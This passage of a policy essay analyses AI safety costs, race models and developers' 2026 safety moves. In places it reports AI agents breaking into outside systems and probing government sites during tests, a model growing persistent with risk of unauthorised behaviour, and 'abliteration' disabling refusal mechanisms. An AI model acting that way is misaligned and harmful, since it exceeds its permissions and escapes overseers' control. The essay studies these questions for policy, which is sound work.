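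Moonshot then tested the model on recently discovered flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that a version trained on the full material broke into 90.5% of the targets within three attempts, and the released version into 81.0%. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the extra training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away.

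The 9.5 points are mostly the benefit of the safety measure rather than its cost, though programmers who would have used the model to find flaws in their own software did lose something. The cost to Moonshot would be any loss in ordinary coding ability, which appears to have been small enough to leave the model competitive. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a public test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This score doesn't isolate the effect of the safety measure, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3. Giving the two versions of K3.1 Pro the same coding tests would isolate it.

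Here too, an attacker could switch to a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the hacking test by Moonshot's count. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid making freely available models more dangerous than the best closed ones already were.

### Do customers pay for safety?

Users have rewarded developers for models that follow instructions, make up fewer facts and don't insult them. These improvements help the paying customer. A filter that stops someone else from making a nerve agent protects the public, and an ordinary customer will notice it only when it blocks a harmless question. In the adoption condition, b is large for safety that helps the customer and close to zero, or slightly negative, for safety that protects the public.

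The low measured costs come from both safety work that serves users and safety work that protects outsiders. Human feedback improved large models' performance because it mainly gave users what they wanted. Anthropic's filters are better evidence of what it costs to protect outsiders. They add about 1% to computing, but cover only a narrow set of dangers. Refusal training and safety-oriented pretraining also mostly benefit outsiders, but the evidence on them comes from fairly small models, with losses ranging from about 1 point to 31. None of these figures covers the most expensive choice, which is not to train or release a capable model because nobody can show that it is safe.

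There is little evidence that customers will pay to protect strangers. According to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic built its first filters under its own safety policy, not because users had asked for them. Some users want less protection. Hobbyists produce and share uncensored versions of open models using "abliteration", the technique Yoon and colleagues used to disable the refusal mechanism in their study.

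Businesses may be more willing to pay for safety, since a model that leaks their data or deletes their files harms them directly, but they would still be paying to protect themselves. A developer could measure what customers would pay to protect other people by selling the same model with and without a weapons filter and comparing the prices, but it would then be selling the help that the filter is meant to block.

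## Does cheaper safety make an AI race safer?

When safety costs less, a developer may build more systems, release them sooner or give them riskier work. Suppose companies have deployed ten AI systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. Researchers then halve each system's risk to 1%, and companies become confident enough to deploy thirty. The expected number of disasters rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the chance of at least one rises to 26%. The overall risk would have stayed about the same if companies had deployed only twenty.

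Whether AI will have a rebound like the one in whaling depends partly on how developers respond to each other, which economists and AI researchers have modeled. They chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the models mainly show which assumptions lead to which results.

### What drivers did with safer cars

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety features, such as seat belts, that the American government had required in new cars since the late 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. Peltzman found no effect on total deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Peltzman argued that better-protected drivers took more risks, a response economists now call *risk compensation* or the Peltzman effect.

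Later researchers mostly found a weaker effect. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved the lives of people in cars, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more dangerous to others.

That is reassuring about seat belts, but AI developers have stronger reasons to take risks than drivers do. A speeding driver may save a few minutes but may also die in a crash, whereas a developer who rushes may win a market, and most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

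### A race with one winner

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

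A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at se/μ = 1/n, so

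s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Teams that know only their own capability gamble more when they are weak. When everybody's capability is public, the leader needs only enough of a lead to discourage the runner-up, so it takes large risks when the two are close. Setting μ at 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody's capability known (%) | Own capability known (%) | Everybody's known (%) |
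|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

More hostility makes disaster more likely here. Adding teams usually does too, but it can lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

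The finding that knowledge of capabilities increases risk has held up less well. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a later model, revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

Armstrong and colleagues did not vary how much safety lowers a team's score, but their model is easy to extend. If each unit of safety lowers the score by k points instead of 1, the score is c − ks and the formula becomes s = μ/(ken). With five fully hostile teams that know nothing, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Lowering k never raises the risk in this race, because the teams build exactly one dangerous system whatever k is.

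That assumption looks doubtful in 2026. Several companies, including Moonshot and Anthropic, offer models of similar ability. A later system might still give its owner a decisive lead, but for now many systems are in use, and their number can grow.

### When better systems are harder to make safe

Jensen and colleagues let each developer buy computing power at a price r and divide it between safety (Xs) and performance (Xp):

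p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β measure how quickly its results grow with more computing. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe.

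A developer's chance q of winning a prize worth 1 is its share of total performance. Let σ be the chance that no developer causes a disaster, and d the loss that each suffers if one does. Each developer then maximises

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for the point where no developer wants to change its spending. Their claims rest on many such searches rather than proofs. They found that, for identical developers, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it.

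Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with a 90% chance of safety. If θ is 0.5, the doubling raises that chance to about 91%. If θ is 2, it lowers the chance to about 86%, because performance improves faster than the developer's ability to control it.

Evidence on θ from the past few years is mixed. The safety tax of human feedback and of Anthropic's weapons filters fell as models improved, so θ may be low for these methods. But Moonshot's model learned to hack without being deliberately taught, as we would expect if θ were high. Nobody appears to have measured θ for the harder problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors.

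Giving cheap computing to only one developer can also backfire. A small discount may push its rivals to cut corners to keep up. A huge discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted better AI for its own sake might keep hurrying even without rivals. Jensen concludes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that offering discounts to developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

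### How much of the improvement is lost to racing?

Cheaper computing helps both performance and safety, but a better safety method raises only A. In the same equations, suppose two identical developers, with α and β at 0.5, θ at 1 and d at 0, each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If A doubles and they don't change their spending, that chance falls to 5.3%. But each developer now gains less from further safety work and more from performance, so both move money from safety to performance, and the chance settles at 6.6%. Racing therefore cancels about 29% of the improvement.

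Gan (2026) reaches a similar figure with a different model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each uses half its computing to make AI more capable and 5% for safety. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

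If safety research became 25% more productive, the companies would raise the share of computing they spend on capability from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 66%, compared with 63% if they had kept to the same pace. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

Both models use invented numbers and could have agreed by accident, so the loss of about a third is not a forecast. Neither model includes new companies entering or existing ones deploying more copies, which made up much of the rebound in the opening example.

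The companies in Gan's model race because being ahead improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan set the strength of this effect so that they would use half their computing for capability. The model therefore shows what would follow if real companies raced this hard, but not whether they do. Requiring each company to use 25% of its computing for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54%, and adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%. The safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to reduce risk without slowing the race.

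*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their taste for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on whether they had fallen behind and on what the other player had done. The models assume this kind of response, although company directors may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

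### When danger was holding developers back

Sometimes developers are careful only because the danger is so great. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop AI. There is no danger while AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once either firm goes beyond it, both face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. (Fudenberg and Koh also allow the risk to grow with distance.)

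A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. These letters are unrelated to the ones in the computing model. Call the yearly rate of disaster λ. The firms' choices then depend on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
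- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to a safe pace, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.45. λ is below the lower threshold of 0.5, so the firms race. If researchers speed up safety work until g is 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms can slow to a safe pace that carries no risk. If someone then invents a way to contain most accidents, λ falls to 0.15, which is below the lower threshold, and restraint breaks down. If the firms then race for ten years, the chance of disaster is 78%.

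Safety research that helps safety knowledge keep up with AI makes it less tempting to race ahead, while research that only makes racing less deadly can remove the reason for restraint. This result assumes that firms can still make money at some safe pace and that each firm can see what its rival is doing. In practice, companies' internal models are often ahead of those they have released. A firm could use the delay before release to build a lead in secret, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes a safe pace harder to sustain.

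Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, argues that fear of disaster may not restrain anybody. Two rivals are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the mental work that people do. The first to deploy it pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the rivals share a prize V, with a fraction S going to the one who came second. Otherwise both suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

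first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same loss, so it cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. Deploying first becomes worthwhile once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), I is 10 and D is 100. At π = 0.5, a developer deploys once the prize reaches 20, although the gamble is not worthwhile in itself until the prize reaches 120. Tan calls the range between these two prizes the "suicide region". If better research raises π to 0.8, the developer deploys at a prize of only 12.5, probably sooner. But the suicide region shrinks to between 12.5 and 37.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%.

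Tan's result assumes that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the developer waits. If both would wait, D matters again. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which rivals choose whether to race and can agree to hold back if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of going first. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a lagging country will often hold back a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile. At least one company, Z.ai, thought it could wait when it postponed releasing its model's weights, though it was delaying an ordinary product and not AGI.

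### When cheaper safety helps

Cheaper safety lowers total risk if it reduces the danger of each system by a larger factor than it increases the number and use of systems. Judging by the models, racing alone would usually leave most of the benefit intact. The greater threat is that cheaper safety leads firms to deploy systems they had held back, either because customers or regulators refused unsafe ones or because the firms themselves were afraid of them.

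The effect of cheaper safety on risk also depends on what developers do with the money and computing they save. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms with more resources always reach AGI sooner, but whether this makes disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market. When the market is above a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

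A regulator could require developers to spend the savings on more safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines a developer with no rivals and finds that moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. If customers could not use the computing that becomes free when capability research ends, less would be lost by taking some from that research as well. But a real developer that took computing from its customers might lose them to a company that had not.

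### What if developers cared more?

In some of these models, changing teams' preferences can reduce risk as much as making safety cheaper. When teams know nothing about capability, safety is s = μ/(ken), so halving hostility (e) has the same effect as halving the cost of safety (k). With five teams, either change cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

In the computing model, d represents developers' concern about a disaster. At first d was zero, so the two developers who each had a 10% chance of causing a disaster would lose only the prize if one happened. If they come to regard a disaster as a further loss as large as the prize, the chance falls to 6.5%, almost the same as when safety research became twice as productive. If both changes happen, it falls to 4.4%. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they counted the harm to society as well as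 their own lost profits.

Caring more about a disaster can also make a developer hurry. If it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, Tan's cancellation no longer holds, and going first has an extra value of D multiplied by the difference in safety. This extra value grows as the developer's fear of a disaster grows. In the earlier example, a developer that believes its system is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing.

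Favouring the more careful competitor does not always help either. Jensen and colleagues found many cases in which cheap computing did more good when it went to the developer who worried less about disaster. With a comfortable lead, that developer could take some precautions, while the careful one would not skip as many to catch up as its rival would in the same position.

Persuading only one company may achieve little. In Gan's model of a three-company race, a common rule that slowed every company to the pace best for the group would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one company adopts that pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of their computing used for capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

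## What has persuading AI developers achieved?

In the race models, one company's caution reduces the danger much less than a rule that slows every company, and AI developers often cite this as their reason for continuing. Even so, by December 2026 developers had written safety policies, built filters against weapons misuse and delayed some training, partly because people inside and outside the companies had urged them to. But no law or agreement yet limited how fast developers could improve their models.

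### Warnings that led people to build AI

Some of the people most worried about AI responded by starting AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent years warning about AI, but in February 2023 Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

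Anthropic has a similar origin. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, left OpenAI with several colleagues, and they founded the company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the risk depended on the choices of the people who built AI, so a careful company could lower it for the whole industry.

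By Altman's account, the warnings backfired. They convinced the founders that AI was dangerous but not that anyone could stop it, which gave them a reason to build it before somebody less careful did. Nobody can say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, since Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and would presumably have kept developing AI.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer paused its training, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

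In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because developers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling the systems that worried people. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about this from today's models.

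This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but the letter also asked for time to write shared safety rules and set up regulators, and that work could have begun without a deceptive model. Three years later, Amodei himself signed a statement complaining that the world still lacked the governance tools to slow AI down.

### A promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and set out safeguards for each. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

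The promise always had an exception, whose wording Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. At first the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

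The policy had real effects while the promise lasted. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed its filters against weapons misuse to comply. The promise therefore came before the filters were cheap, much as the threat of regulation came before heavy investment in CFC substitutes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

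In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast the industry moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. The policy still lists recommendations for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Altman had reasoned the same way in 2015 when explaining why to start developing AI.

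Anthropic's review gives other reasons. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was ambiguous. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, policymakers in Washington had become more interested in economic growth and competition than in safety.

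Cost largely determined which safeguards Anthropic kept. It kept those it had managed to introduce alone "at reasonable costs" and stopped promising the much stronger ones, some of which may be impossible for a single company. A RAND report found that no one could yet meet the security standard meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. The new policy also promises a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if Anthropic can do so at no greater cost than the rival, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do it. In terms of the adoption condition, Anthropic will commit in advance to safety with a small k, but to safety with a large k only in special cases, such as when it has a clear lead over everyone else or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards of their own.

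Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. Because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a costly pause, the promise also gave the company a reason not to admit it. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits and the regular risk reports that the new policy requires. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

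### From July to November 2026

Five months later, 1,171 people who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, though they did not ask for a pause.

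That summer, AI agents at several companies broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI paused some of its training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in early September the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A few days later, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He uses the term to mean giving companies time to make each model safe, and letting outsiders confirm that they have, without halting training altogether.

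On 25 September OpenAI disclosed more incidents and, within hours, paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The security improvements it had made after the first pause had proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). Three days later the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its own researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

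The next day, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

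On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

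Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, later that day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, a promise that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But the essay also defends competition because it "drives progress" and helps to stop anyone from gaining too much power.

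Companies give up much more with some of these steps than with others. Moonshot's models gained about 5 points on a coding test in three or four months, and at that rate a two-week wait means losing less than a point. The wait also applies only to using the new model in further research. Anthropic's training delay lasts at least a month from the announcement, which would mean losing a point or two. A company that already had auditors and a board committee gave up almost nothing by signing the accord.

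### Did arguments or incidents change their minds?

The case for slowing down was at least three years old by 2026, so it can't by itself explain why companies acted then. Amodei says two things convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also concluded from one of that summer's incidents at OpenAI that the group of agents involved could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable.

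Neither of these is a moral argument. Amodei had been working on the risks of AI since at least 2016, so he didn't need persuading that they mattered. He had changed his mind about how soon they would arrive and how much good a delay would do. In the adoption condition, w depends on both how much harm the owners expect and how much they mind it, and Amodei had come to expect more harm.

OpenAI's conduct fits this too, since both of its training pauses came soon after incidents. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, executives heard warnings from staff both before and after the incidents, but acted on them only afterwards.

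The earlier arguments may still have helped. A company that had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI might have treated the break-ins as an ordinary security problem, fixed the fault and carried on training. The July statement is also some evidence that argument works, because it relies on a forecast about automated research and mentions no incident. But some of the signatories had watched the acceleration from inside AI companies. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of measuring what AI can do.

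### Pressure from staff

AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, which gives executives a reason to listen to them. Siddiqui links OpenAI's new caution in September partly to resignations and to warnings from former researchers that spread widely online. The company then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. But by then it was facing public embarrassment and questions from lawmakers, so executives already had other reasons to do what staff were asking. The incidents probably made staff more influential, and it's hard to separate the effect of staff persuasion from the effect of the incidents.

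The number of signatures on the July statement may overstate the pressure on employers. Signing did not require anyone to threaten to resign, and the statement made its request to the government. An employee could support it and continue training the next model. Its main use may have been to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary, which was the reason John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave for signing. A researcher who worries privately may say nothing if everyone else seems content, but it is harder to believe that everyone is content once the chief scientists of several rival companies have signed.

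### What the companies stood to gain

Commercial motives could explain some of this. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription. Such a company gives up less by pausing training if it can use the idle chips to serve customers. Anthropic was among the leaders, and a shared limit on the pace of development tends to favor whoever is ahead when it begins.

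Self-interest explains the calls for common limits better than it explains Anthropic's decision to delay alone, because delaying alone gives rivals time to catch up. But Anthropic had other reasons to look careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its leaked prospectus it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lotz points out that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for restrictions were growing. DuPont began supporting limits on CFCs when it expected them anyway, and an AI company in late 2026 could reasonably expect a tougher Congress.

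Politics shaped the accord even more clearly. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. But after a summer of break-ins he needed some response, and the accord gave him one without a new law. It also let the companies show that they were acting without having to submit to a regulator.

The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributed. The incidents best explain when OpenAI stopped, and years of argument help explain why its leaders and Amodei saw the incidents as more than a security fault. Self-interest mostly explains why the companies accepted these particular measures, which were voluntary and brief.

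### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Nearly all the appeals of 2026 call for coordination. The July statement says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone and asked for common standards, according to Outlook Business. Anthropic acted alone on only the first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan, which was to admit embedded evaluators. The second step needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of which would be legally difficult without government support, and the third needs an agreement with governments such as China's.

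We would expect this from the adoption condition, since a rule that applies to every company removes most of the risk of losing business to a rival. American match manufacturers said much the same before 1912.

But a company can also ask for a rule because it doesn't expect to get one. The president opposed any slowdown, so an appeal to the American government in the autumn of 2026 committed a company to little. A better sign of sincerity is whether a company supports a particular bill that would cost it money, and what it does before the bill passes. By that test, Amodei's second essay is better evidence of sincerity than his first. It proposes laws on testing, auditing and speed, and announces some voluntary steps towards them. But those steps are small compared with the slowdown of a year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

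### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a company can change its rivals' behaviour even without a law. He calls this the *race to the top*, in which one developer's safety practices push others to match them. Rivals can copy the safety methods a company publishes, and its reports about risk help the public judge the whole industry.

Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

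When researchers prefer to work for careful companies, neglecting safety can cost a company money, even if its owners don't care about safety. Suppose a safety practice costs $10 million a year, and each researcher who goes to a more careful rival costs the company $500,000 in lost work and higher pay offers. The practice pays for itself if it keeps 20 researchers a year from leaving or refusing to join. In the adoption condition, the gain from easier hiring has the same effect as extra sales (b).

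The quick spread of safety policies after 2023 suggests that companies do copy a rival's safety practices to compete for staff, although they may also have copied Anthropic to please governments. This influence is probably strongest for practices that are inexpensive and easy to see. Job candidates can read a published policy but can't easily check how carefully a company trains its models, and no plausible saving on recruitment would cover the cost of a year's delay. The same influence could also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will follow Anthropic in dropping the pause promise.

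Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it pulls its rivals along in both races. That might be worthwhile if the "top" were safe enough, but Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruiting method but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much candidates care about it.

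As with the rebound in whaling, a careful developer may displace careless practice but also make everyone go faster. Amodei accepts that there is a "real tension" here, because the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on staying in front.

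In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should set the pace at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing that the company already does. In his view, independent monitoring fails when the government doesn't enforce it, especially when a lot of money is involved.

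The history of chimney sweeping supports Karpf on enforcement, since Parliament's Acts did little until the police had to enforce them. The history of CFCs supports Karpf less on motives, because it shows that a rule can be sound even if it helps the company that proposed it. DuPont expected to profit from the treaty it supported, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. However, DuPont's successor later tried to delay better coolants, which is a good reason not to let a company write the rules.

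Amodei's November essay addresses part of Karpf's criticism, though he doesn't present it as a reply. He asks for legislation, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that companies that obey a safety law should still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause. Anthropic's training delay, which also came after Karpf wrote, shows that the company is willing to give up some time, but not that it would give up its plan to sell shares.

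### Technologies that people turned down

Societies have sometimes refused a valuable technology without waiting for a better replacement. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied for the research group AI Impacts.

The first is geoengineering, which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion, yet nobody has deployed it, and climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. The second is nuclear power. Public opposition led Italy to ban it and American regulators to impose rules that made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought COVID-19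 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but medical ethics committees rarely permit them.

These cases are the best evidence that norms can hold back something very valuable. They don't show that people were right to refuse, and Korzekwa thinks the present nuclear rules are badly mistaken. People had alternatives in every case, since power companies could burn coal and vaccine makers could run ordinary trials. But the alternatives were slower or dirtier, so they can't explain the refusal the way cheap kerosene explains why households stopped buying whale oil.

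Individual scientists were surprisingly influential. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Accidents and scandals also mattered. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa isn't sure whether such events cause the opposition or just give opponents good examples, and the same doubt applies to the summer's AI incidents.

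Refusal can also keep a technology expensive. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction and costs began to rise. The opposite happened with solar panels, whose early buyers made them cheap for everyone else. Refusal might work less well against AI, because a company can keep improving a model in its own laboratory without selling it.

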